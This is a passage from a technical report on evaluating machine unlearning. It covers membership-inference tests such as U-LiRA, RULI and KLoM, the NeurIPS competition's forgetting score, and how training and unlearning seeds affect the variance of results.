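u / (u + v)

and answers "unlearned" when this exceeds one half. A perfect unlearning method would make the two curves identical, so the probability would always be exactly one half.

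The rescaling in step 5 spreads out probabilities that are bunched just below 1. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. The rescaled scores usually look more like a bell curve than the raw probabilities do.

For the typical cat, suppose that models never trained on it have scores centered on 3 (a probability of 0.95) and unlearned models have scores centered on 5 (0.993), both with a standard deviation of 1. The model under test gives "cat" a probability of 0.989, a score of 4.5. At that score, the curve for unlearned models is about 2.7 times as high as the other, so the membership probability is 0.73. Across many such models, the test would be right 84% of the time. Accuracy can't detect this difference, and a loss of 0.011 doesn't look unusual for a photograph of a cat.

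The test works equally well if unlearning overshoots. If the unlearned models' scores had centered on 1 instead of 5, the curves would be just as far apart.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that comparing likelihoods is the best possible way to choose between two known distributions. U-LiRA only approximates this, because it reduces each model to one number and assumes that the numbers follow a Gaussian, which may not be true after unlearning. For one CIFAR-10 image, the unlearned scores had a long tail on one side, and U-LiRA distinguished the two kinds of model with only 50.1% accuracy. A version that fitted a flexible curve instead reached 55.6%. In an artificial example where the distribution had two peaks, the same change raised accuracy from about 58% to nearly 80%. A failed U-LiRA attack therefore doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the datapoint.

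### What U-LiRA found in image classifiers

Running all seven steps separately for thousands of datapoints would take far too much computation, so Hayes and colleagues used the same models to test many datapoints. They trained 256 ResNet-18 classifiers, each on a random half of the CIFAR-10 training images, so each image was in the training data of about 128 models. They then ran unlearning on every model with 40 different forget sets of 200 images, all from one class, for a total of 10,240 runs.

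They used half of the resulting models to fit the curves and tested the other half. For each of the 5,000 images in the class, they had 128 models that had unlearned it and 128 that had never trained on it. Unlike in step 3, the models in the second group had also gone through unlearning, but with other images as the forget set. The experiment therefore measured whether someone with an unlearned model can tell a forgotten image from one the model never trained on, which is not quite the same as whether the unlearned model resembles a retrained one.

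For comparison, they ran the simple population test described earlier, whose accuracy fell from over 78% to below 55% after SCRUB or the sparsity method. U-LiRA did about as well before unlearning, but afterward its advantage over random guessing was two to three times that of the simple test. If the simple test scores 55%, U-LiRA scores 60–65%. Unlearning has then removed more than four-fifths of the original 28-point advantage as measured by the simple test, but only about half as measured by U-LiRA.

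The unlearning methods rank similarly under both attacks, though. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a test that takes little compute may be enough to find the better of two methods, even if it overestimates how well both work.

The averages also hide opposite effects on different images. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify than before unlearning. One method, which freezes most of the network and fine-tunes the rest on the retain set, had hardly any effect on how easy most images were to identify.

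Retained images lost privacy as well. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, made nearly 70% of them easier to identify, a larger share than SCRUB or the sparsity method did. Hayes and colleagues attribute this to the extra training on the retain set and suggest using differential privacy during that training. However, they measured the change from the original model, and retraining can also make retained images easier to identify, as seen earlier in Fu and colleagues' figures.

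These classifiers were trained on only half of the training data, without the usual random cropping and flipping, and reached just 73% test accuracy. They probably memorize more than well-trained models do, so the exact percentages may not apply to those models. The attacker in U-LiRA also knows the training procedure, the unlearning method and the kind of data involved, which few outsiders would. This knowledge is useful for evaluation because a weak attacker's failure is little evidence of forgetting.

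### Forgetting random strings and then overshooting

Hayes and colleagues also tested a language model, Google's PaLM 2 S. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary questions and answers plus 300 extra examples: 100 random strings of letters and digits, 100 invented private details such as a person's salary, and 100 false or adversarial answers. Afterward the model could complete all 300 from their prompts. They made 20 models this way and 20 without the extra examples, then unlearned one group of 100 at a time, running U-LiRA after each pass.

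One unlearning method fine-tuned the model on the retained data. After two passes, the losses on the random strings overlapped heavily with those of models that had never seen the strings, and the attack's accuracy dropped sharply. From the third pass onward, the losses were too high. By the tenth, the attack identified the forgotten strings as well as it had before unlearning, but now because their losses were unusually high.

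The losses on the private details moved slowly toward the right values, and after ten passes the attack was still about 80% accurate. Someone who had to remove random strings and private details together would have to stop after two passes to keep the strings from overshooting, while the private details were still far from their targets. Each curve was fitted to only ten models on each side, but the overshoot was too large to be estimation error.

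One remedy is to give each string its own stopping point. Hayes and colleagues tried this with gradient ascent (though a figure caption names the fine-tuning method instead). They computed the average log probability of each random string under models that weren't trained on it. During unlearning, they dropped a string from the training batches once its log probability fell below that value, and ended the run when they had dropped more than half of the strings.

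Many of the dropped strings kept getting less likely anyway. Hayes and colleagues think the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string, so unlearning the remaining strings also raised the loss on those that had already reached their targets. At the end of the run, U-LiRA's accuracy was still over 75%, which they consider better than their other results but far from a success.

### How the NeurIPS competition scored forgetting

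The 2023 competition on forgetting photographs of faces drew 1,121 teams. To rank them, the organizers devised a single score, which Triantafillou and colleagues describe. It estimates the ε in the (ε, δ) definition of unlearning separately for each photograph in the forget set.

The evaluation starts with 512 retrained models and 512 unlearned ones. To save computation, the unlearned models are all made from one original model. For each photograph, every model gives a rescaled confidence score like U-LiRA's. The evaluation then tries many simple rules for telling the two groups of scores apart. Some rules use one threshold, while others use two and assign any score between them to the more tightly clustered group. The two-threshold rules are included because some unlearning methods produce scores that cluster in the middle of the retrained models' range.

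Each rule has two error rates. Let a be the share of unlearned models that it mistakes for retrained ones, and b the share of retrained models that it mistakes for unlearned ones. The link to ε follows from the definition:

1. Let S be the set of models that the rule classes as retrained.
2. A retrained model is in S with probability 1 − b, and an unlearned model with probability a.
3. The definition requires 1 − b ≤ e^ε · a + δ.
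4. Therefore ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − b) / a).

Applying the same argument to models that the rule classes as unlearned gives ε ≥ ln((1 − δ − a) / b). The evaluation takes the larger of the two bounds for each rule, then uses the largest value over all the rules as its estimate of ε. With δ treated as zero, if the best rule for a photograph has a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, the estimate is ln(0.7 / 0.1) = 1.95. If no rule does better than a = b = 0.4, the estimate is 0.41.

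A rule that makes no errors gives an infinite ε. When only one of the two rates is zero, the evaluation discards the rule, on the assumption that more models would have produced an error. With 512 models of each kind, the smallest nonzero rate is 1/512, so any finite estimate stays below ln 512, about 6.2.

The next step is to sort the estimates into bins of width 0.5, with each bin worth half as many points as the one below it. The photograph with ε = 1.95 is three bins above the one with ε = 0.41, so it gets an eighth as many points. The forgetting score F is the average number of points across the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues considered using the largest ε instead, but found that many methods looked equally bad on their worst photograph.

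The final score multiplies F by two accuracy ratios:

final score = F × (unlearned retain accuracy / retrained retain accuracy) × (unlearned held-out accuracy / retrained held-out accuracy)

The entry with the highest F reset 99% of the weights in most of the network's layers before fine-tuning on the retain set, and adjusting for the accuracy ratios lowered its score more than any other entry's. SCRUB, by contrast, had high retain and held-out accuracy but a low F.

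The estimates for single photographs varied widely within each method. Some photographs had an ε near the maximum under all twelve methods in the comparison, and others were easy for every method. The hardest photographs often differed between the two entries with the highest F, so a method with a good average may still fail on the particular photograph someone asked to have deleted.

Apart from sampling error, every ε here is a lower bound, because a better rule might give a larger one. But the evaluation also biases ε upward, because it chooses the best rule on the same models that it uses to measure the rule's errors. When Triantafillou and colleagues measured the errors on fresh models, F rose somewhat but the order of the methods stayed the same.

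Evaluating a method this way requires retraining hundreds of models, even though approximate unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that this much computation makes sense only if a method tested once can be trusted on new forget sets, which would need strong evidence.

### Why the accuracy gap is a poor substitute

Many studies use the *accuracy gap*, which takes much less compute to measure. It is the absolute difference between the unlearned and the retrained model's accuracy on the forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues plotted this gap against F and found that methods with similar gaps could have very different values of F. They conclude that the gap is not a good proxy for unlearning in the (ε, δ) sense.

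Fine-tuning left forget-set accuracy at 93.6%, compared with 85.6% for retrained models, a gap of 8.0 percentage points. The paper calls this gap the "lowest", which would make fine-tuning the best method by that measure, but the same sentence says fine-tuning performs poorly on both measures. "Lowest" is probably a slip for "largest". If so, fine-tuning does poorly on both the gap and F, and the evidence against the gap as a measure comes from the other methods.

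We would expect this disagreement from the example of the two cats at the start of this section, because F counts both changes in confidence and errors that cancel in an average. But comparing methods by F favors the competition entries, because the teams developed them to raise this score.

### KLoM and the random-classifier objection

Georgiev and colleagues found a loophole in U-LiRA. An "unlearning method" can pass the test by replacing the model with one that gives random answers. Those answers don't depend on whether a datapoint was forgotten or never seen, so U-LiRA can't separate the two groups and its accuracy is 50%, the score for perfect unlearning.

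They work through an even simpler case, in which the unlearned model has the same score of 7 on every input. The attack compares this score with the curve for unlearned models, which peaks at 7, and always labels the datapoint "unlearned". This is right for every forgotten datapoint and wrong for every unseen one, which averages to 50% accuracy. The variant in Hayes and colleagues' image experiment has the same weakness, because both of its curves come from unlearned models and would peak at 7. In either version, the models under test are all unlearned, and the attack's accuracy does not depend on whether they behave like retrained ones.

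The loophole also occurs in practice. With gradient ascent on CIFAR-10, Georgiev and colleagues brought U-LiRA's accuracy close to 50% just by raising the learning rate until accuracy on held-out images had dropped by about 20%. Hayes and colleagues guarded against this by tuning each method for usefulness as well as forgetting and by discarding failed runs. The objection is therefore to using U-LiRA's accuracy without such checks.

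Georgiev and colleagues propose a measure that compares unlearned and retrained models directly. It is called KLoM, for "KL divergence of margins". The margin is a score for how strongly a classifier favors the right label over the others, and the KL divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. To compute it for one datapoint:

1. Train 100 models without the forget set.
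2. Train 100 models on all the data and unlearn the forget set from each.
3. Record every model's margin on the datapoint, and sort the margins of each group into a histogram with 20 bins.
4. If P is the share of retrained models in a bin and Q the share of unlearned models, add up P · ln(P / Q) over the bins.

KLoM is zero when the histograms are identical. The formula fails on empty bins, so they get a share of 0.00001, which limits the score to about 12. Georgiev and colleagues compute KLoM for points in the forget set, the retain set and the held-out set, and report the average and the 95th percentile for each. A method that matches most points but fails badly on a tenth of them will therefore score poorly at the 95th percentile.

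A random classifier fails this test because retrained models usually favor the right label strongly on retained and held-out images, and a random classifier doesn't. If none of the retrained models' margins fall in the bin that holds all the unlearned models' margins, the score is about 11.5, close to the maximum. The competition's F would also detect the random classifier, because a simple threshold could separate the unlearned models from the retrained ones.

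KLoM can also understate how much unlearned models differ from retrained ones, because its formula is not symmetric. Suppose half of the retrained models have margins in bin A and half in bin B, while all the unlearned models have margins in B. The score is about 5.1. If the two groups are swapped, the score is only 0.69, even though the models in A are easy to recognize as unlearned, since retraining never produces such a margin. The (ε, δ) definition has two inequalities to rule out both cases, and an evaluator could compute KLoM in both directions for the same reason.

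Measured by KLoM, earlier methods often did worse overall than leaving the original model alone.

### Supplying the missing targets

To test how well an unlearning method would do if it were given its targets, Georgiev and colleagues fine-tuned the original model to reproduce a retrained model's outputs on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This method, which they call *oracle matching*, came close to retraining on the forget, retain and held-out sets with less than 5% of the computation, not counting the retrained model that supplied the targets. Datapoints that had reached their targets mostly stayed there as training continued.

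Hayes and colleagues' stopping rule for random strings also used the right targets, but it failed. It may have failed because it only stopped pushing a string once the string had passed its target, and didn't pull it back if it kept going, while oracle matching penalizes an output for being on either side of its target. The two experiments used different kinds of model and data, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

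Oracle matching needs the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary. Georgiev and colleagues therefore predict the targets. For each datapoint x, they estimate a weight β for every training example i, which says how much the presence of i in the training data changes the model's output on x. The predicted output after removing the forget set F is

predicted output on x = original output on x − sum of β_i(x) over all i in F

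Fine-tuning toward these predictions, a method they call *datamodel matching*, did nearly as well as using real retrained outputs.

Most of the computation goes into estimating the weights. The main results used 20,000 models trained on random halves of the data, although 1,000 were enough for the method to work. Georgiev and colleagues don't count this computation when comparing methods because one set of weights can serve many deletion requests. A faster way of estimating the weights used a thousandth of the computation and gave worse results, though they were still better than those of the earlier methods.

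One of x's weights is its effect on itself, which is essentially Feldman's memorization score. Using only these self-weights was good enough for random forget sets, whose examples are mostly unrelated. The predictions were worse for sets of similar examples, especially for the hardest datapoints, for the same reason as with the near-duplicate pair described earlier.

Datamodel matching still failed on some retained images, perhaps because the fine-tuning undid part of the original model's overfitting. The experiments covered image classifiers with 10 and 17 classes. With many more classes, or with a language model's vocabulary, predicting every output this way would take far more computation.

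### What attacks from 2025 and 2026 have changed

Hayes and colleagues chose their forget sets at random within a class, and most randomly chosen images leave little to detect. In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead tested the images whose presence in the training data was easiest to detect. They ran LiRA on ordinary CIFAR-10 models to find 600 of these "vulnerable" images, unlearned them together with 600 images that the models had barely memorized, and attacked only the vulnerable ones.

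The RULI attack resembles U-LiRA but fits flexible curves instead of Gaussians. The table shows the share of forgotten images that each attack detected when set to wrongly flag only 1% of never-trained images, where guessing would detect 1%. The U-LiRA figures come from the RULI paper's own reimplementation.

| Images under attack | Attack | Caught after SCRUB | Caught after the sparsity method |
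|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one class | U-LiRA | 1.13% | 0.5% |
| Random, one class | RULI | 1.7% | 1.37% |
| Vulnerable | U-LiRA | 8.6% | 1.6% |
| Vulnerable | RULI | 11.8% | 1.4% |

For SCRUB, the choice of images mattered much more than the choice of attack. SCRUB leaked a good deal about the people most at risk, but an evaluator who attacked random images would have concluded that it leaked almost nothing.

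Naderloui and colleagues also separate two questions that a single U-LiRA score can blur. The first is whether an attacker who sees only the unlearned model can tell a forgotten image from one that was never in the data. The second, which decides whether the model has forgotten under the retraining standard, is whether its output on the forgotten image could have come from a retrained model. The sparsity method did well on the first, as the table shows, but badly on the second. RULI distinguished that method's outputs from those of retrained models with 81.1% accuracy, compared with 67.4% for SCRUB's. The sparsity method presumably changes the model's behavior on forgotten and unseen images alike, which hides the forgotten ones without reproducing retraining.

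Their results support the competition's finding about accuracy. SCRUB and a version of gradient ascent had nearly the same accuracy gap on the forget set, 7.5 and 7.75 percentage points, but RULI caught 8.53% of the vulnerable images after SCRUB and 22.75% after gradient ascent. Both methods leaked less when the forget set contained only vulnerable images. Naderloui and colleagues suspect that in a mixed set, averaging the updates over each batch makes the vulnerable images' contribution to the update too small. However, another method, NegGrad+, leaked slightly more with vulnerable images alone.

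Unlearning also reduced accuracy on vulnerable images in the *retain* set. A retrained model classified 96% of them correctly, but the four unlearned models averaged 65%. Accuracy on the whole retain set was still between 94% and 98%, so the usual check would have missed most of the damage.

Fu and colleagues (2026) let the attacker compare a model's outputs before and after unlearning. Their attack classifies each datapoint as forgotten, retained or never seen. It uses the same rule for every datapoint, so it is a population test rather than a successor to U-LiRA. On Tiny ImageNet it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing among equally common groups.

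That experiment used SISA, the exact unlearning method with several sub-models described earlier, so the attack's success is not evidence that the deleted data still influences the model. A model that has truly forgotten a photograph usually becomes less confident about it, and anyone who queried the model before and after the deletion can notice the drop.

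## How random seeds enter the comparison

Two models trained with the same code on the same data usually differ, and unlearning can work better on one than on the other. Some of the gap between an unlearned model and a retrained one may therefore be due to chance. Repeating the experiment shows how much, if the repetitions vary the right sources of randomness.

### Where chance enters

| Source of chance | What it changes | What fixes it |
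|---|---|---|
| Initialization | The parameters' starting values | Training seed |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when the model trains on them | Training seed |
| Augmentation and dropout | Random crops and flips of the images, and units switched off at random during training | Training seed |
| Draw of the forget set | Which examples the model has to forget | Usually a separate seed |
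| Unlearning run | Batch order, random labels or added noise | Unlearning seed |
| Evaluation | For example, the text that a language model generates when tested | Evaluation seed |
| Hardware | The order in which a graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers | No seed, only slower deterministic settings |

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) measured several of these sources separately. For each source, they trained 100 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, varying only that source. The standard deviation of the held-out loss was 0.0074 for initialization, 0.0082 for data order and 0.0083 for hardware. It was 0.0072 when everything varied at once, so the separate effects are not additive.

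Training amplifies any small difference. Summers and Dinneen changed a single parameter by the smallest amount that a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, the altered model's accuracy already differed from the original's by ten points. When they repeated this with other parameters, the finished models varied about as much as models with entirely different initializations. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) confirms that one source of randomness can produce the full variation, but only if training runs to the end. After a single pass, one source alone gave 25–40% less variance than three together.

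Language models show a similar pattern. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss for a model with 300 million parameters was 0.0076 when only initialization varied, 0.0072 when only data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Each estimate comes from just five models, so the differences among the three estimates mean little.

*The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) found that tiny changes reliably make training runs diverge only in an early "chaotic" phase, and that the effect fades quickly afterward. This suggests that models fine-tuned from a shared checkpoint will differ less than models trained from scratch.

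Hardware can affect the result because computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1000 − 1000) + 0.4 gives 0.4, but 1000 + (−1000 + 0.4) gives 0 because −999.6 rounds to −1000. A GPU splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them can change the result. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication typically gives the same result every time on one device, but another type of GPU may add the same numbers in a different order. Some other operations vary even on a single machine. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) reports that 1,000 training runs that differed only because of this variation produced 1,000 different sets of parameters, though their losses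 were similar.

Drawing the forget set at random adds a different kind of chance variation. It matters when researchers test a method on one random forget set and want the result to hold for others, but not for an actual deletion request, which names particular data. Results vary most for small sets. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) uses a score between 0 and 1 for how closely forgotten records resemble retained ones inside a network. Over five draws, the standard deviation of this score reached 0.112 for forget sets of at most 12 records but never exceeded 0.015 for sets of 1,000 or more.

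If one seed controls all the sources of randomness, their effects can't be separated. In *SUPREME*, Andreou, Lanyon and colleagues (2026) unlearned random sets of at most 18 photographs from face classifiers. With random labels, accuracy on the forget set averaged 49 percentage points below the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 34 points over ten seeds. Each seed changed the initialization, the data order, the forget set and the unlearning run together. Andreou and colleagues plan to separate these effects in later work.

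### Training seeds and unlearning seeds

Changing the training seed requires training another model from scratch, while changing the unlearning seed only requires running the unlearning method again on an existing model. Rerunning unlearning usually takes far less time, so many papers repeat only that step.

*Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) reports results from three unlearning seeds for each of two language models and finds small standard deviations. It concludes that the method's behavior is not "an artifact of any single training draw". But the repetitions varied only the unlearning and the evaluation, so they can't show how the method would behave on a differently trained original model.

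*Neuralyzing the Trace* (2026) uses a design better suited to that question. It fine-tunes both the original and the retrained model with five different seeds and applies every unlearning method to each pair. However, it uses the same unlearning seed throughout, so if that seed happens to favor one method, averaging over the five pairs won't remove that advantage.

A seed can also control less than a reader expects. In *Unmerge* (2026), it controls only initialization, while the data order stays fixed. In one of the paper's two settings, retraining starts from a fixed checkpoint, so all three seeds share a single retrained model as their reference. The reported spread in that setting leaves out any variation in the reference.

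Giving the original and the retrained model the same training seed doesn't remove the effect of chance. The two models can start from identical parameters, but removing the forget set changes the batches, so the runs soon diverge. Cosma and Finke used matching seeds and at first trained on all the data at every step, so that batch order couldn't matter. When they switched to batches of 128 records, their main measure of leftover influence changed sign for three of the four unlearning methods.

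### Why a deterministic method looks more certain than it is

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD) is an unlearning method that shrinks the parameters that matter most to the forget set. It is deterministic in principle, so running it ten times on one original model gives the same unlearned model each time and a standard deviation of zero.

That zero spread doesn't measure how much results vary between original models. Suppose a deterministic method leaves 2% accuracy on a forgotten class with one original model, 30% with a second and 9% with a third. Someone who has only the first model will report 2% with no spread, however many times they run the method. A method that adds random noise would show some spread across repeated runs, so it would look less reliable even if its results varied less from one original model to another.

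In the NeurIPS competition, using one original model had the opposite effect and made a deterministic method look worse. That evaluation compares a distribution of unlearned models with a distribution of retrained ones, so too little spread counts against a method. Triantafillou and colleagues later compared three designs:

- train new original and retrained models for every repetition of the evaluation
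- train one large set of each and repeat only the unlearning
- make all the unlearned models from a single original model

The first two designs gave similar forgetting scores and the same ranking. The third, which the competition used, underestimated the score of the entry that relied least on chance. Triantafillou and colleagues suggest that such a method has trouble covering the whole range of retrained models when it always starts from the same model, especially if that model happens to be a bad starting point.

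### Splitting the variance in two

Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, worked out how much each kind of repetition contributes. Suppose an experimenter trains I original models and runs the unlearning method J times on each. The result of run j on model i, such as its accuracy on a forgotten class, is

Z_ij = μ + a_i + e_ij

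Here μ is the average over all possible models and runs, a_i is model i's average minus μ, and e_ij is the result of run j on model i minus that model's average. σ²_train is the variance of a_i, and σ²_unlearn is the variance of e_ij averaged over models. The variance of the overall mean follows in three steps.

1. All J runs on model i share the same a_i, so averaging them leaves a_i unchanged. It reduces the variance of the other term to σ²_unlearn/J.
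2. The average result for one model therefore has variance σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J.
3. The I models are independent, so averaging over them divides this by I.

variance of the mean = (σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) / I

More unlearning seeds reduce only the second term. More training seeds reduce both.

UNSIR is an unlearning method that first damages the model with specially trained noise and then repairs it on retained data. For this method, Lanyon and colleagues estimated σ²_train at 38.6 and σ²_unlearn at 22.9 squared percentage points, each averaged over ten cases in which a model had to forget a whole class. The margins below are 95% intervals, extending 1.96 standard deviations on either side of the mean.

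| Training seeds | Unlearning seeds for each | Unlearning runs | Actual margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | ±12.5 points |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | ±12.2 points |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | ±4.9 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | ±4.0 points |

In the first row, the experimenter sees only the spread among ten runs on one model. From that spread, they would calculate a variance of 22.9/10 and a margin of about ±3 points, a quarter of the actual margin. With 100 runs on the same model, the calculated margin shrinks to ±0.9, but the actual margin hardly changes. Using ten training seeds with one unlearning seed each gives a much better estimate and still takes only ten unlearning runs, but it requires training ten models.

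In the last row, runs on the same model share that model's random variation, so the 100 runs are not independent. Treating them as independent would suggest a margin of about ±1.5 points. The right margin comes from averaging the ten runs on each model and then measuring the spread of the ten averages.

The formula depends on the number of separately trained models, not on perfect control over the seeds. Lanyon and colleagues left nondeterministic GPU operations switched on, so training twice with the same seed could have produced two different models. But they trained each model once and then reused it, so any hardware noise in its training became part of σ²_train.

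When the result is a gap from the retrained model, variation between retrained models adds to the variance. With K separately retrained models, each with variance σ²_retrain, the variance of the gap is the expression above plus σ²_retrain/K. If the forget set is a whole class, this extra term is practically zero, because every retrained model fails on a class it was never trained on. For other forget sets, relying on a single retrained model can introduce a large error.

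Image generation provides an independent example of the same arithmetic. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained the same image generator 25 times, each with a different training seed, and scored each model on ten different samples of its images. Retraining changed the score 3.2 times as much as drawing new samples did. Drawing more samples from one model made its score more precise but did not reduce the differences between models.

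### What 75 training seeds showed

*Deep Unlearn* (Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues, 2024) had already suggested that the original model matters. It tested 18 unlearning methods on original models from ten initialization seeds, and results could vary from seed to seed even when each method's settings and the data splits stayed the same. The NeurIPS competition's own ranking used single training seeds, as Lanyon and colleagues say of its experiments, but the main experiments in the later analysis drew many original models.

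Lanyon and colleagues used 75 training seeds and ten unlearning seeds for each, which gives 750 unlearned models for every method and forget set. They trained ResNet-18 classifiers from scratch on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-20, which groups the same images into 20 broader classes. The model had to forget a whole class in ten cases, and one of the original 100 classes while keeping the rest of its broader class in five others.

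The table shows the variance of accuracy on the forgotten class or subclass, in squared percentage points, for the three methods that use randomness by design. Bad Teacher trains the model to imitate a randomly initialized network on the forget set and the original model on the retain set.

| Method | Whole class: training | Whole class: unlearning | Subclass: training | Subclass: unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
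| Bad Teacher | 2.2 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| UNSIR | 38.6 | 22.9 | 32.2 | 27.7 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 43.4 |

Unlearning seeds can matter more than training seeds. When the random-label method had to forget a subclass, the variance from unlearning was six times the variance from training. Running many unlearning seeds on one original model would capture most of the variation in that case, but would miss more than half of it for UNSIR. On the retained classes, neither source produced a variance above 0.8 for any of the three methods, so a single model was a fairly safe guide to retained accuracy.

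Individual classes differ widely from these averages. For UNSIR, the training variance had a standard deviation of 48.2 across the ten whole-class cases, larger than the average variance itself. The margins above describe an average case, so they could be much too wide or too narrow for a particular class.

Lanyon and colleagues measured accuracy on test images of the forgotten class and called it "forget accuracy". No model had trained on these images, so in this report's terms it is held-out accuracy for that class, not forget-set accuracy. Measuring on test images affects the variances.

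First, accuracy can't go below zero, and the retrained model also has zero accuracy on a forgotten class. The zeros for random labels mean that essentially every unlearned model had zero accuracy, though their losses could still have differed a lot.

An average over a class also hides how much the results for individual images vary. In Summers and Dinneen's experiment, accuracy typically varied by only about a quarter of a percentage point between training runs, yet two models disagreed about roughly 11% of the test images. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) compared ten fine-tuning runs of image classifiers and found that statistics on how each training image is forgotten correlated only moderately between runs, at 0.37–0.59. The variances for whole classes therefore can't be used to estimate how much the loss on one training example varies, which has to be measured separately.

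### An error in the code for selective synaptic dampening

SSD should have had an unlearning variance of zero, but the published code gave different results with different unlearning seeds. Lanyon and colleagues traced this to how the code measured each parameter's importance.

The measure is based on Fisher information. For each parameter, it takes the slope of the loss on each example, squares it, and averages the squares. SSD shrinks the parameter if this average is large enough on the forget set relative to the retain set. The published code instead averaged the slopes within each batch and then squared the average.

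Suppose four examples have slopes of 3, 3, −3 and −3. Each square is 9, so the correct importance is 9. The published code would give different answers depending on the batches:

| Batches of two | Average slope in each batch | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) and (−3, −3) | 3 and −3 | 9 |
| (3, −3) and (3, −3) | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Gradients with opposite signs cancel when they are in the same batch, so the computed importance is wrong. The importance also depends on the order of the examples, which the unlearning seed controls. The same error affected LFSSD, a variant of SSD.

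The correction reduced the unlearning variance to zero for both methods. Its effect on the variance from training seeds was mixed.

| Version | Forgotten: whole class | Forgotten: subclass | Retained: whole class | Retained: subclass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, published code | 0.1 | 6.2 | 120.0 | 22.7 |
| SSD, corrected | 455.2 | 295.1 | 93.0 | 0.6 |
| LFSSD, published code | 0.0 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 10.7 |
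| LFSSD, corrected | 0.0 | 43.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Lanyon and colleagues write that their version is more stable across training seeds. The table supports this for the retained classes. For the forgotten classes, corrected SSD is far less stable, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points when a whole class is forgotten. This is also the clearest case of a deterministic method whose results look more certain than they are, because repeated runs on one model would show no spread.

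The correction itself may not have caused the variance. Lanyon and colleagues kept the settings that others had chosen for the published code, and they say the corrected version still needs tuning. Work on a related method gives good reason to think that the old settings no longer fit. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) found the same shortcut in two popular software libraries for training models on one task after another. When van de Ven replaced it with the exact calculation, the best value of the main setting changed by orders of magnitude. With unsuitable settings, corrected SSD may forget the class in some models and barely touch it in others, which would produce a variance of this size. Because the 455 comes from an untuned method, it may be a poor guide to SSD at its best.

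### How many seeds are enough

With a fixed amount of computing time, extra unlearning runs are worthwhile only up to a point. Let c_train be the time needed to train one model and c_unlearn the time needed to unlearn and evaluate it once. A budget C pays for I = C/(c_train + J·c_unlearn) models. Putting this into the variance formula shows that the variance is proportional to

(σ²_train + σ²_unlearn/J) × (c_train + J·c_unlearn)

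This is smallest when

J = √[(σ²_unlearn / σ²_train) × (c_train / c_unlearn)]

The best number of unlearning seeds rises when unlearning results vary a lot or training is slow. It doesn't depend on the total time available, so any extra time should go to more training seeds.

In the experiments above, training a model took about 1,000 seconds. Running and evaluating UNSIR took about 200 seconds, mostly for the evaluation. The formula gives J = 1.7, which rounds up to 2. With 20,000 seconds available, the options compare as follows.

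| Unlearning seeds for each model | Models trained | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | ±3.8 points |
| 2 | 14 | ±3.7 points |
| 10 | 6 | ±5.1 points |
| 95 | 1 | ±12.2 points |

The first two options are almost equally good, so an experimenter who doesn't know the variances loses little by running the unlearning once on each model.

Lanyon and colleagues also calculated how many training seeds would give a 95% margin of ±1 point for accuracy on the forgotten data. The numbers below are averages over their forget sets, with one to five unlearning seeds for each training seed.

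| Method | Whole class | Subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1 | 56 |
| Bad Teacher | 12 | 43 |
| UNSIR | 184 | 160 |
| SSD, corrected | 1,749 | 1,134 |

Halving the margin takes about four times as many seeds. The calculation assumes that results follow a bell curve, which is unreliable for accuracies near 0% or 100%, as Lanyon and colleagues point out. Using a single seed for random labels makes sense only in hindsight, because it takes many trained models to learn that the variance is zero.

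Few experiments need a margin of ±1 point. In the face-recognition experiments by Andreou and colleagues, UNSIR left a ResNet-18's accuracy on forgotten people 89 points above the retrained model's, with a standard deviation of 2 points over ten seeds. One seed would have been enough to show the method had failed. Hundreds of seeds are needed only when the difference that matters is a few points and the method varies as much as UNSIR did on CIFAR.

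### Ranking models and language models

Lanyon and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model that ranks documents for search queries. Ten simulated users, some possibly malicious, trained it jointly through their clicks. The model then had to unlearn the malicious users' influence over 1,000 rounds of updates. Under all three click patterns they simulated, results varied much more across ten training seeds with one unlearning seed each than across ten unlearning seeds with one training seed. The ranking model was linear, with just 46 inputs, so the problem isn't limited to large neural networks.

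Their language-model experiment was smaller. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the fictitious authors in TOFU with five training seeds, then ran each unlearning method once on every model. With gradient ascent, the five results covered nearly the full range of possible scores for general usefulness and for TOFU's "forget quality", which compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. Because each method ran only once per model, the experiment can't show how much of this spread came from training and how much from unlearning.

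Small differences can also grow during unlearning. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) repeated its unlearning experiments on a language model with four random seeds and tracked the log-likelihood of the text to be forgotten, which is the loss with its sign reversed. The confidence intervals were narrow for the first few steps and then steadily widened. Measuring a method that runs for more steps may therefore require more seeds.

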